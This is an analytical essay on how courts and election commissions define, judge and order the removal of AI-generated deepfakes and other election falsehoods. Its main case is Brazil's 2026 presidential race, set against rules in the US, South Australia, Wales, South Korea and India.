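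Citizen observers, the volunteers who traditionally watch polling stations, understand local slang and online trends, which helps them investigate deepfakes, according to *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, the National Democratic Institute's guide to monitoring AI in elections. They can also keep watching between elections, when manipulative stories often take root. But their funding is falling, and the guide advises them to narrow their scope because they cannot monitor everything. A commission with a small budget might get more from paying these groups to report local fakes than from buying software that misses slang and jokes.

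### What private messages hide

None of these observers can see much of what people send each other privately. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipients, and not the company, can read them. A false notice about polling stations could pass through thousands of family and neighbourhood groups without appearing in the posts that a commission's software collects.

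Fact-checkers and election officials can ask people to forward suspicious messages to a tip line. These reports can reveal that a fake exists, but not how many people have received it, because they come only from people who are suspicious and know whom to tell. Officials may also learn about a fake late. If it circulates in private groups for a day before somebody posts it publicly, a commission that warns the candidate three hours after the public post has met its response-time target, but many voters will already have seen the fake.

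Governments could see more private messages by weakening encryption, but a ruling party could then read its opponents' campaign plans. That would endanger an election far more than most of the fakes the government might find. It is safer to tell voters before polling day where they can check the date, place and rules of the vote, so that anyone who receives a false notice in a private group can find the correct information.

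## Deciding what counts as deception

After someone finds a suspicious clip, an official or a judge must decide whether it breaks a rule. Some countries ban false statements of fact, while others ban realistic imitations of people, punish only deliberate deceit, or allow almost anything that is labeled. Five weeks before Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the country's Superior Electoral Court had to choose between these approaches in a case about a video that its makers had openly presented as artificial.

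### The avatar at the convention

Brazil's Liberal Party met in São Paulo on 25 July to confirm Senator Flávio Bolsonaro as its candidate for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, and could not communicate with the public. The party instead showed an AI-generated avatar of him, which endorsed Flávio in a synthesised voice. *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the avatar explicitly identified itself as a simulation.

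President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's coalition complained to the electoral court, and the wording of the court's rules seemed to support the complaint. Since 2024 the rules have banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video "to create, replace, or alter the image or voice" of anyone, living, dead or fictitious, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consents. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign replied that a clearly labelled simulation should not count as a deepfake. Correio Braziliense (2026) pointed out that the rules also made no provision for party conventions.

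Two months before the convention, the judges had read this ban very strictly. The Superior Electoral Court's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) concerned Evandro Leitão, who ran for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. Leitão had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to back him. He argued that the editing was crude and obviously humorous. A regional court cancelled his R$15,000 fine because it thought the video could neither help nor harm a candidate. The Superior Electoral Court restored the fine, and in May 2026 its seven judges unanimously upheld that decision. They called the ban "objective", meaning nobody had to prove the video could mislead a voter.

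On 1 September the court changed its position. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists three conditions that content must now meet to be an illegal deepfake. It must be synthetic, be realistic enough to confuse a voter, and create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. Campaigns may still use stylised avatars, drawings, unrealistic caricatures and software that only improves picture or sound.

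Justice André Mendonça had proposed the realism condition a week earlier. As Ribeiro (2026) summarises it in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*, the test is whether the result could pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it. Five of the seven judges accepted the new definition. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva would have banned any synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidate, however unrealistic. Floriano de Azevedo Marques thought the existing rule already banned deepfakes broadly.

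Four of those five judges had joined the May ruling, so they reversed their position in less than four months. Leitão's celebrity video might be legal under the new definition. That definition is more sensible than the old reading, which left little room for obvious jokes, but the court adopted it after the campaign had begun. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026), the decision could affect more than 50 other election cases, including some about videos that simulated political support.

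In a separate vote, the judges decided four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. Kássio Nunes Marques, the court's president, wrote for the majority that the ban covers only campaign advertising. The avatar had appeared before the official campaign began, at an event that Jamaica Gleaner's *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) describes as private. Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. They argued that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, it became unlawful when it went out live on social media.

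The dissenters have the better argument, since a convention that anyone can watch online reaches the same voters as an advert. The majority's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's August decision, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). On 13 June a congressman allied with Lula posted an AI video of a football match in which Lula's team beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. The court provisionally treated the post as illegal early campaigning, although it appeared six weeks before the convention. The majority could reply that the football video attacked a rival and had no label, and that parties are entitled to present their candidates at conventions, but neither point explains why the live stream made no difference.

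The judges' earlier opinions explain the vote at least as well as who appointed them, though a losing campaign will probably see it as partisan. Jair Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, and both voted not to punish his son. Lula appointed the two lawyers on the electoral court, Azevedo Marques and Aranha, and both dissented. But Dias Toffoli, whom Lula had put on the Supreme Court, voted with the majority, and Azevedo Marques had taken an equally strict line in the football case, where it hurt Lula's side.

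The ruling did not settle whether the avatar broke the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who oversees his sentence, had warned that it might.

### Four tests applied to the avatar

A ban on false statements of fact would probably not have covered the avatar. An endorsement is a recommendation, not a statement of fact, and the one factual claim behind it, that Jair Bolsonaro wanted his son to be president, was true. Azevedo Marques defines falsehood more broadly. He wrote in the football case that invented speech is false in itself because the person never spoke the words, even if it helps them. By that standard, a speech that the American congresswoman Jennifer Wexton gave in 2024 would count as false, because she had lost her voice to illness and used an AI copy of it.

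A test of realistic imitation depends on what viewers would believe. People in the hall had just heard that it was a simulation, so the avatar could hardly have fooled them. Someone who saw only the last twenty seconds on a phone might have thought Bolsonaro had recorded a message. The court's definition doesn't specify which of these viewers matters, and the judges did not have to decide because the majority excluded conventions altogether.

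Under a test of intent, the disclosure would be strong evidence in the campaign's favor. Texas has used this test since 2019, in a law that covers videos "created with the intent to deceive". A stranger who cut out the disclosure and reposted the rest would have that intent even though the campaign did not, so the same images could be lawful or unlawful depending on who posted them. Intent is a sound basis for punishment, but it works poorly for quick decisions because a supervisor usually has to find the person before proving what they meant.

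Canada learned that punishing a false claim requires proof that the speaker knew it was false. Its election law bans certain false claims about candidates, such as invented criminal records, and in 2018 parliament removed the word "knowingly" from the offence. An Ontario court then struck down the offence because a person can intend to affect an election without knowing that a statement is false (Barajas-Servin, 2026, *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable*). Parliament restored the knowledge requirement. A supervisor could reasonably correct a false claim without establishing that its author knew it was false, but should not fine anyone without that proof.

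The disclosure test is the simplest to apply, and the avatar passed it, at least in the hall. Mendonça also used it to decide the football case. He accepted that campaigns may use satire, sporting metaphors and exaggeration, but wrote that the fault lay in showing realistic images of real politicians without a clear and prominent notice that AI had made them. The congressman could post the video again with a label. The test's main advantage is that it leaves the political message alone. But a label only works while it stays on the video, and anyone can remove it by trimming the clip.

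Applied to other clips, the four tests give very different answers:

| Test | Bolsonaro avatar | Connolly video | Leitão's celebrities | Old McEntee footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | No | Yes | Yes, if meant seriously | Yes, because an old offer appeared as new |
| Realistic imitation | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | No, the footage was genuine |
| Intent to mislead | Hard to show | Likely, but someone must find the maker | Hard to show | Likely, but someone must find the poster |
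| Missing label | No, unless someone trims the clip | Yes, apart from "AI" in the account's name | Yes, according to the complaint | No AI to label |

The McEntee clip, an old video in which an Irish minister seemed to offer citizenship by email, falls outside every rule that depends on the use of AI. A country that bans only deepfakes therefore gives campaigns a reason to mislead with real footage. The avatar presents the opposite problem, because a country that bans only false statements cannot object to large numbers of agreeable digital politicians.

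### What American judges allow

The US Constitution makes several of these tests hard to use. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose free-speech protection merely because it is false. A government usually has to identify a further harm, such as fraud or damage to someone's reputation. A government that restricts political speech because of its content also has to show that a narrower law would not work.

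California failed to separate parody from deception. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Two months later the state banned people from maliciously distributing realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Parody was legal only with a label in large type, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

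Kohls challenged the law, and a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025. In his view, candidates could answer a fake with their own speech, and defamation law already dealt with the worst cases. That month he also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block deceptive election content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

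Candidates may find his first point unconvincing, because a fake that appears on the eve of the vote leaves no time to reply. But the law applied for 120 days before an election, which left time for plenty of replies, and a test based on harm to "electoral prospects" could cover almost any effective satire.

Minnesota's law, which has so far survived, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe are real, and only people who know they are spreading a fake or recklessly ignore the possibility. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged this law too. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls had no standing to sue, because his labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the law, and that Franson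 had waited too long to ask for urgent help.

A federal appeals court upheld that refusal, again without deciding whether the law was constitutional. X, the social media company, had filed its own challenge in April 2025. Minnesota's realism condition helped the state, since parodists have little basis for challenging a law that plainly excludes parody. The law might still fail against a plaintiff with a stronger case.

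Thirty-one states now have laws on political deepfakes. Mendez's decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind judges elsewhere, but any state that bans political deepfakes can expect the same arguments. A label is easier to defend than a ban if it is short and readable, but not if it covers the joke.

### South Australia and Wales

South Australia has gone much further than any American state could. Since 1985 it has banned election adverts that contain a purported statement of fact that is materially inaccurate and misleading. As Barajas-Servin notes, the law does not cover opinions or predictions. The state's electoral commissioner considers complaints and can ask an advertiser to withdraw an advert or publish a retraction. If the advertiser refuses, only the state's Supreme Court can order it to comply.

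The law covers leaflets as well as AI videos, which avoids the gap that the McEntee footage exposed. It also covers disputes that an election official might prefer to avoid. A Labor official was convicted over a television advert from the 1993 campaign that claimed the Liberals would close any school with fewer than 300 students. The Supreme Court upheld both the conviction and the law in 1995. A judge can look up a rival's published plans, but a claim about what the rival will do with them is close to a prediction.

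Wales has promised a broader ban but has not decided what it will cover. Since 27 June 2026, Welsh ministers have had a legal duty to make rules against false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect who wins a seat in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Ministers must still write an order and get the Senedd's approval before there is any new ban, which Barajas-Servin expects to happen before the 2030 election. They can decide which statements and speakers to cover, whether a person must have known that a claim was false, and whether breaking the rules is a crime.

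Those ministers belong to a party that will fight the same election. Plaid Cymru, which pressed for the ban, governs with 43 of the 96 seats, so it needs at least six votes from other parties to be sure of passing the order. This check is useful but weaker than writing the offence into an act that members could amend line by line. Two Senedd committees objected to leaving so much to ministers. The only vote against the bill came from Reform UK, now the main opposition. A definition of lying that the government agreed without its largest opponent would start with little credibility.

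Barajas-Servin would replace the general ban with three narrower bans on false claims about how to vote, demonstrably false factual claims in campaign material, and synthetic impersonation. The last two need more care than the first. Someone would still have to decide whether a party's figures on hospital waiting times are "demonstrably false" when each side can choose a different starting year. Impersonation is easier to judge, because the only question is whether the candidate said or did what the recording shows.

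British ministers have nonetheless refused to ban deepfakes of politicians, as Mortimer reported, partly because no test reliably identifies them. But a court does not need software to establish that Catherine Connolly never withdrew from the Irish presidential race, because she can testify and her campaign can produce its records. The objection is more serious when a politician disowns a recording of a private conversation, because the only witnesses may have reasons to lie and the politician's denial proves nothing.

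Britain already has an offence of making false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but it applies only to elections and judges have interpreted it narrowly. It would not have helped George Freeman, the MP in the fake video about defecting to Reform UK, because he was not standing in an election and the supposed defection was political rather than personal. In a 2019 judgment on Boris Johnson's campaign claims, judges noted that parliament had twice chosen not to ban political falsehoods more generally. Ministers could still extend the existing offence to realistic fabrications of a candidate speaking on any subject, without introducing a general ban.

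### Lies about voting

The strongest case against letting officials judge political truth comes from Ohio, where a state commission had that job. In 2010 an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing a congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for President Obama's health care law, and the two sides disagreed about whether that law would pay for abortions. Driehaus complained, and a panel of the commission found enough evidence for the case to go ahead. The billboard's owner refused to put up the ad. Driehaus lost the election and dropped the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the statement was false. Even without a ruling, the complaint had helped keep the statement off the billboard. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016.

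No official could have settled that dispute by looking up a fact. But officials can check claims about polling day, because the date, opening hours, required documents and names on the ballot are already in an official record. Even the US Supreme Court, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), said it did not doubt that states may ban "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". A narrow British law of this type makes it an offence to falsely announce a candidate's withdrawal for electoral advantage. The Connolly video would clearly have fallen under such a law.

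The reply to the objection therefore holds only for rules and arrangements that officials fixed in advance. It does not cover claims about how the vote is going, because the election authority may itself be at fault. On 3 June 2026, South Koreans who posted that their polling station had run out of ballot papers were often telling the truth, while some officials were entering false turnout figures. An authority with power over "false information about voting" should not be able to use that power against complaints about itself.

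Some claims fall between the two. "Your vote won't count" may be a lie about procedure, a complaint about the electoral system or a reasonable comment on a safe seat. A supervisor should leave it alone unless it comes with a specific false instruction, such as telling people to vote by text message. It should treat the Irish posts alleging that the nomination process was illegal the same way. The commission could publish the rules and let people compare them with the posts.

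### Whether courts or commissions decide better

Courts have clear advantages in contested cases. Judges hear both sides and give reasons, and dissenters can say publicly what they think the majority got wrong. Anyone can now compare the votes on Bolsonaro's avatar with what the same judges wrote about a football video. A commission that quietly asks a platform to delete a post leaves no such public record.

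Courts are slow. Even Brazil's electoral court, which is unusually well placed to act, took 38 days from the convention to decide the avatar case, and Leitão's case ended about 19 months after the election it concerned. A single judge can issue an urgent order faster, but that leaves the decision to one person. Judges are also not trained in synthetic media, and the expert evidence they receive can be unreliable. In the Minnesota case, the state's expert on misinformation submitted a declaration that cited nonexistent articles because he had used ChatGPT to help prepare it. The judge refused to consider the declaration.

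Another weakness of Brazil's arrangement is that one court writes the rules, interprets them and decides who has broken them. The court narrowed its own ban in September without a vote by any other body. A separate legislature would have been slower, but campaigns would have known before July whether an avatar could speak at a convention. The judges could have avoided much of the trouble by defining "deepfake" when they revised the AI rules in March.

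An election commission does better at judging claims it can check against its own records. It knows where every polling station is and can confirm within minutes that a vote has not been cancelled, so it should not need a court's permission to publish a correction. Disputes about what a candidate said, or whether a claim about a rival is false, should go to judges, preferably ones who did not write the rule. South Australia comes closest to this division, since its commissioner can ask an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement but needs a court order to compel it.

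## Ordering content removed before the vote

Ruling that a video is illegal does little for voters until the video is taken down. On 21 October 2026, four days before Brazil's presidential run-off, Kássio Nunes Marques, president of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), suspended 20 social media posts that attacked President Lula. According to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026), Lula's campaign had complained about 32 profiles with a combined 1.4 million followers. It accused members of Congress who support Flávio Bolsonaro of spreading deepfakes in an organised way. The order covered posts by Bolsonaro and three federal deputies, and barred all four from posting the material again.

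### From complaint to removal

In Brazil, a removal order usually starts with a complaint from a rival campaign, whose lawyers send the court links to the posts and identify the rule at issue. If the complaint looks sound and waiting would cause harm, one judge can order removal before hearing from the person who posted the material. The court gives the platform a deadline and can fine the company for missing it. That person can then defend the material, and the full court confirms or cancels the order.

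The court has also ordered Lula's side to remove content. In early October the order covered posts by Lula, his wife Janja and several deputies that criticised Flávio Bolsonaro. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026) reports that the orders took effect at once but still had to go to the full court. Brasil de Fato's *TSE forma maioria para remover posts sobre Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) describes one such review in late September, when judges voted three to one to keep offline posts that linked Flávio Bolsonaro to a supposed plan against Brazil's patron saint.

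Acting before hearing the defence makes the procedure fast but also risky. Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, imagine a candidate who is embarrassed by an old but genuine video and tells a platform that AI made it. Fearing a penalty, the platform deletes the video without letting the person who posted it reply. Leite and Azeredo suggest giving that person 12 or 24 hours to respond in doubtful cases. This would work well a month before the vote, but on the last night of a campaign it would leave a fake online until the polls opened.

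A rule the court adopted in March 2026 makes the genuine video harder to defend. When manipulation is too difficult for the complainant to prove, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the person who posted the content, who must then show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a critique by three Brazilian digital rights groups, warns that campaigns could use the rule against authentic recordings. Someone who filmed a speech on a phone may have no record proving that they didn't use AI, and someone who only shared the clip is even less likely to have one. Judges have to give reasons for shifting the burden, and they should refuse to shift it unless the complainant offers some evidence of fakery beyond a denial.

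### The emergency powers of 2022

The court set its fastest deadlines during the 2022 contest between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. On 20 October, ten days before the run-off, it gave platforms two hours to remove false or seriously misleading claims about the electoral process, with a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each further hour. Close to polling day, the deadline fell to one hour. The court could act without waiting for a complaint, and its president could extend an order to identical copies without a new case. If a platform repeatedly disobeyed, the court could suspend access to it for up to 24 hours.

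Brazil's prosecutor general challenged the resolution as censorship. The Supreme Federal Court let it stand within days and upheld it in a final ruling in December 2023.

The two-hour rule covered only claims about how Brazil votes and counts, but the court's ordinary powers reached much further. A week before adopting the rule, the full court ordered the producer Brasil Paralelo to take down a Twitter post that tied Lula to several corruption scandals. Itabira Online reported that the post's video showed press coverage of schemes investigated while Lula was president, and that Lula's lawyers objected that it distorted the stories. A court that removes a misleading arrangement of real news reports has to judge what viewers will conclude from it, and reasonable viewers may disagree.

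### How regional courts applied the 2024 rules

In February 2024 the court added rules on AI that, besides banning deepfakes, required labels on other synthetic content and prohibited chatbots that simulate a conversation with a candidate. Platforms became liable if they did not remove certain content "immediately", including unlabelled AI material. Boselli and colleagues ask whether "immediately" is counted from publication, a user's complaint, the company's own discovery or a court order. A company that cannot tell which applies has a reason to delete any content that might break the rules.

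The municipal elections of October 2024 were the first test of the new rules. Leite and Azeredo searched the regional electoral courts' rulings from March to December 2024 for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 310. Some of these barely dealt with the rules, and the search left out orders by single judges, so 310 is not a count of deepfakes or removals.

In a fake news bulletin from Icatu, a town in the state of Maranhão, a copy of the newsreader William Bonner announced that local councillors, missing for more than three years, had turned up. The regional court treated it as a joke and took no action against it. The same court ruled against a video from Santa Luzia, also in Maranhão, in which politicians appeared to confess to belonging to a corrupt gang. The editing was crude, but the judges reasoned that a lawyer might recognise the fake more easily than many of the town's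 45,160 voters.

When videos were sent by WhatsApp, courts considered how widely they had spread. In Sergipe, judges accepted that someone had faked a mayoral candidate's voice to praise a rival, but found no violation because there was no evidence that the video had spread widely. In Maranhão, an open group with more than 700 members was enough. A court in Pernambuco upheld a fine of R$20,000, relying on WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" notice, which appeared on some of the messages.

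Limited reach is a poor reason to leave a proven fake online, because a removal order can do much less once the fake has spread widely, though reach is a sensible guide to the size of a fine. The courts have a better argument for leaving a fake up when it was shared in a small, private group, since Brazil's rules exempt consensual messages in restricted groups.

Judges also disagreed about how much proof they needed. The Pernambuco court needed no expert because anyone could hear that the voices did not belong to the pictures. The Minas Gerais court cancelled a judgment against a council candidate because nobody had tested the audio. Its own judge could tell that someone had cut the recording, but not that AI had altered it. The difference in penalties helps reconcile the two rulings, since the Minas Gerais candidate faced an eight-year ban from office, which should require stronger evidence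 than a fine or a deletion.

In Pranchita, Paraná, a party posted photographs of people at an Independence Day parade alongside its candidates and logos. The post contained no invented speech, but the regional court held that it falsely implied the people pictured supported the party. The court relied on a part of the 2024 rules that covers any misleading manipulated content, so that part could also apply to genuine but misleading footage like the McEntee clip.

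Leite and Azeredo conclude that the rules gave judges the tools they needed while leaving room for harsh criticism. Their article appeared in the electoral court's own journal and discusses a selection of cases, so it cannot show how often the courts ruled correctly.

### The last 72 hours

For 2026 the court added a blackout on new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote such content, even with a label. Platforms must remove violations immediately, on their own initiative or when a court orders them to.

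Boselli and colleagues think the court had in mind an AI video from Buenos Aires. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, it showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. Brazil already banned deepfakes all year round, so on the strictest reading of that ban, the blackout prohibited only what was illegal anyway. But since September, because of the ruling in the avatar case, the year-round ban has covered only realistic fakes. The blackout's wording is broader and also covers a labelled cartoon of a candidate that was legal before the blackout began.

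The blackout makes a ruling within hours more realistic because a judge only has to decide whether a video is new, synthetic and shows a public figure, not whether it would fool anyone. However, it also blocks some harmless satire for four days, and a campaign can still post its AI videos on the Wednesday, before the blackout starts, and leave them up. The judge must also establish that a clip is synthetic, which is hard when the clip is well made.

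Another 2026 rule requires a platform that knows about a removal order to also take down posts that reproduce the same content "in whole or in part", without waiting for a new order. A judge can also alert other platforms. Without this rule, a campaign would need a new order for every repost. But a journalist who shows ten seconds of a fake to debunk it also reproduces part of it, and video-matching software will not distinguish that clip from a repost.

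### What 804 cases show

By 21 October 2026 the court had registered 804 technology-related actions about the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). These cover disputes about WhatsApp channels and social media tactics as well as deepfakes. The total is for actions filed and is not broken down by AI use, outcome, speed or party.

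The closest figure to a count of AI cases is still the more than 50 that the September deepfake ruling could affect. Jornal de Brasília says these include cases about invented opinion polls, and some may concern other races. On removals, Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026) cites a newspaper's search of the court's electronic noticeboard, which found 41 decisions involving Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro by mid-September. The number needs some caution because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and does not name the newspaper. The count also includes separate decisions about the same content on different platforms or in different formats.

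Many of those 41 did not involve AI. The court took down posts linking Lula to the PCC, a criminal organisation, and others linking Bolsonaro to its rival, the Comando Vermelho. It removed a Lula advert that said prosecutors had charged Bolsonaro with money laundering but left out that the case had closed in 2022. It suspended a campaign song, "Rap do Silva", because it did not name Lula's running mate, as electoral law requires. The AI cases included invented scenes of Flávio Bolsonaro with the former banker Daniel Vorcaro, and a synthetic Jair Bolsonaro asking people to vote for Lula. The court refused to remove other adverts about Flávio Bolsonaro and Vorcaro because they were based on real events.

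*TSE dá a Lula mais vitórias que derrotas na campanha contra Flávio* (Ramalho, 2026) counts 313 wins and 182 defeats for Lula at the court by 24 October, a 63% win rate. Lula was also ahead at the court in the first round, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Guerra jurídica no 1º turno teve Nossa Senhora, debate e mais vitórias* (2026), although his campaign complained about Nunes Marques's conduct once the run-off began. Not every win is a removal, because a campaign also wins when the court rejects a complaint against it. One of Ramalho's examples is Bolsonaro's failed attempt to act against a channel run by André Janones, a congressman who supports Lula.

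The court's speed is harder to judge. Meio News reports that simple complaints about adverts and posts generally get quick decisions, but that is not a measurement. In the football video case, the full court did not rule on the urgent order until August, at least seven weeks after the post appeared. According to the complaint, as quoted by the TSE, the video had 30,600 views on a profile with about 727,000 followers. Most of those views presumably came long before the seven judges voted.

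### South Korea and India

South Korea's ban on election deepfakes lasts much longer than Brazil's blackout. Since January 2024, nobody may make or share realistic AI-generated images, audio or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even with a label. Outside that period a label is enough. The National Election Commission enforces the ban without a court. It tells a website or platform to delete the material, and the company must comply without delay. The company or the person who posted the material has three days to object, but the objection goes to the same commission.

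The commission found 388 illegal deepfake posts around the April 2024 parliamentary election. Around the June 2025 presidential election, it asked for more than 10,000 such posts to be deleted. It referred very few people to the police by comparison, including three in May 2025.

Such a steep rise probably has several causes. AI tools had become cheaper and better, a presidential race attracts more mockery than a parliamentary one, and the commission had more practice at searching. The figures do not separate these causes or show how many of the deleted posts would have deceived anyone. After the false turnout entries of June 2026, South Koreans have reason to want someone outside the commission to check a sample of the deletions.

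India relies on short deadlines instead of a ban before polling day. Its rules on synthetic content, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels and give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove illegal material after a court order or a notice from an authorised government official. A more senior official reviews the government's notices every month, so the review stays inside the executive and may come after the election.

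The Election Commission of India works mainly through the parties. In May 2024 it told them to take down deepfakes and other false content within three hours of learning about it. In October 2025 it told them to label AI-generated images and video across at least 10% of the visible area, and to keep records of how they made this material. When a party deletes its own post after an advisory, there is no removal order to count, so a low number of orders would not mean that little content had come down. Advisories also do nothing about anonymous accounts that no party admits to running.

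The commission can also go directly to a platform. In April 2024 it ordered X to take down four posts by politicians and parties. X withheld the posts for the rest of the election, but it disclosed this publicly and said it disagreed with the orders. That disclosure let Indians judge the orders for themselves.

| | Brazil | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | An electoral judge | The election commission | A court or government official; the election commission also instructs parties |
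| Special period | 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after | 90 days before the vote | None |
| Time to comply | Two hours under the 2022 rule; "immediate" in the AI rules | Without delay | Three hours |
| Who reviews it first | The full electoral court | The same commission | A more senior official, for government notices |

Of the three, Brazil gives the person who posted the content the best chance of a public, reasoned review. South Korea's system can handle far more posts, and India's sets the clearest deadline for companies. India's system is also the easiest for a government to abuse, because officials who answer to ministers can order content removed while those ministers are campaigning.

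### Measuring speed

A useful record of removals would first measure time from when the post appeared. Legal deadlines start much later, when the platform receives the order. Suppose a fake gets half of all its views in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. The table shows what share of those views an order would still prevent.

| Time from posting to order | Platform's deadline | Views prevented |
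|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 36 hours | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 3 hours | 4% |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 5% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 35% |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 40% |

If the court takes a day to issue an order, even a two-hour deadline for the platform prevents only about a twentieth of the views. Cutting the court's time from 24 hours to six helps far more than cutting another hour from the platform's. Real posts do not spread this smoothly, and some go unnoticed for days before a famous account shares them, so a late order can still help. Borges concludes in *The possibility of removing disinformation content by digital platforms* that court orders alone cannot keep up, and that platforms should also act on their own under clear criteria, subject to a later check.

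The median, the time by which half of all cases are finished, is a better summary of a court's speed than the average. A court that handles nine complaints in three hours each and a tenth in 30 days has a median of three hours and an average of about 75 hours. But it should publish its slowest cases too, because the tenth complaint may have been the most important.

### Measuring errors, balance and reappearance

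The reversal rate, the share of orders that a higher body cancels, is the obvious measure of mistakes, but it depends on which orders are counted. If a court issues 100 urgent orders, reviews 20 before the vote and cancels four, it has reversed 20% of the orders it reviewed but only 4% of all its orders, and nobody knows whether the other 80 were correct. A low rate can also mean that judges are reluctant to contradict a colleague. A stronger test would be to have outside lawyers assess a random sample of decisions, with the candidates' names hidden where possible. The sample should include refused requests, since leaving up a fake is also a mistake.

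Partisan balance is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose one campaign files 40 strong complaints and wins 30, while its rival files 200 of mixed quality and wins 60. The rival has twice as many wins, but the first campaign has a success rate of 75% against 30%. Either side could use these figures to claim that the judges are biased, even if they are impartial. Actions also vary in size. Alves (2026), in *Flávio leva ao TSE mega-ação para censurar políticos, artistas, sindicatos e imprensa*, describes one case that Bolsonaro's campaign brought against politicians, artists, unions and news outlets. In a count of actions, it has the same weight as a complaint about a single post.

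Comparing similar cases reveals more about the court's fairness than counting Lula's 313 wins. The PCC and Comando Vermelho posts made nearly the same unsupported accusation against opposing candidates, and the court removed both. One matched pair proves little, but a researcher who found 50 could draw much firmer conclusions.

Reappearance is how much of the removed material is back online after a set time, such as a day. A platform can fully obey an order while copies circulate elsewhere, as they did after Meta took down the Connolly video. Monitors could search the main platforms at fixed intervals for a sample of removed clips. They should check how many of the copies come from news reports or fact-checks, so that a platform doesn't improve its score by deleting those.

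Brazil could publish most of this largely through existing systems. In July 2026 the TSE (2026) opened a public repository of its rulings on electoral disinformation. The repository contains decisions of the full court, so the most useful improvement would be to add single-judge orders, with the times of posting, complaint, ruling and removal. Under TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026), companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil must also submit compliance plans with measurable indicators, and reappearance could be one of them. Boselli and colleagues point out that the March resolution does not clearly require anyone to publish the plans, and leaving them unpublished would defeat much of the purpose.

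### A court that writes its own rules

The objection that Brazil's electoral court judges cases under its own rules is even stronger for removals, because the same judges order content taken down and then hear the appeals. Under the 2022 powers, they could also start cases themselves. It is harder for a defendant to argue that a judge has misread a rule when that judge, rather than the legislature, may have written it.

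The court first answers that Congress gave it this job. The electoral law requires it to regulate online campaigning in line with the technology of each election, and allows it to issue instructions until 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing. The court approved the 2026 rules on 2 March, after a public consultation and three days of hearings in February. Boselli and colleagues, who have many criticisms, credit it with adopting several proposals from civil society and dropping one of its own that people had attacked at the hearings. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, adds that the judges relaxed other rules to prevent a repeat of past "episodes of censorship", for instance by allowing spontaneous political expression in universities before the campaign.

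The Supreme Federal Court has also backed it twice, by upholding the 2022 resolution and by leaving electoral rules to the TSE when it rewrote the law on platforms' liability in June 2025. This support is weaker than it sounds, because three Supreme Court justices also sit on the TSE.

Under the same electoral law, the court's instructions must not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain. A ban on labelled, truthful AI content in the last 72 hours seems to restrict a right, though the court can reply that the law already limits campaigning around polling day. The timing of the 2022 powers is harder to defend. The court adopted them more than seven months after the March deadline and ten days before the vote, too late for anyone to hold a hearing. The emergency was real, since the candidate who later lost had spent months attacking the voting machines without evidence,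 but the judges who declared it also gained the powers.

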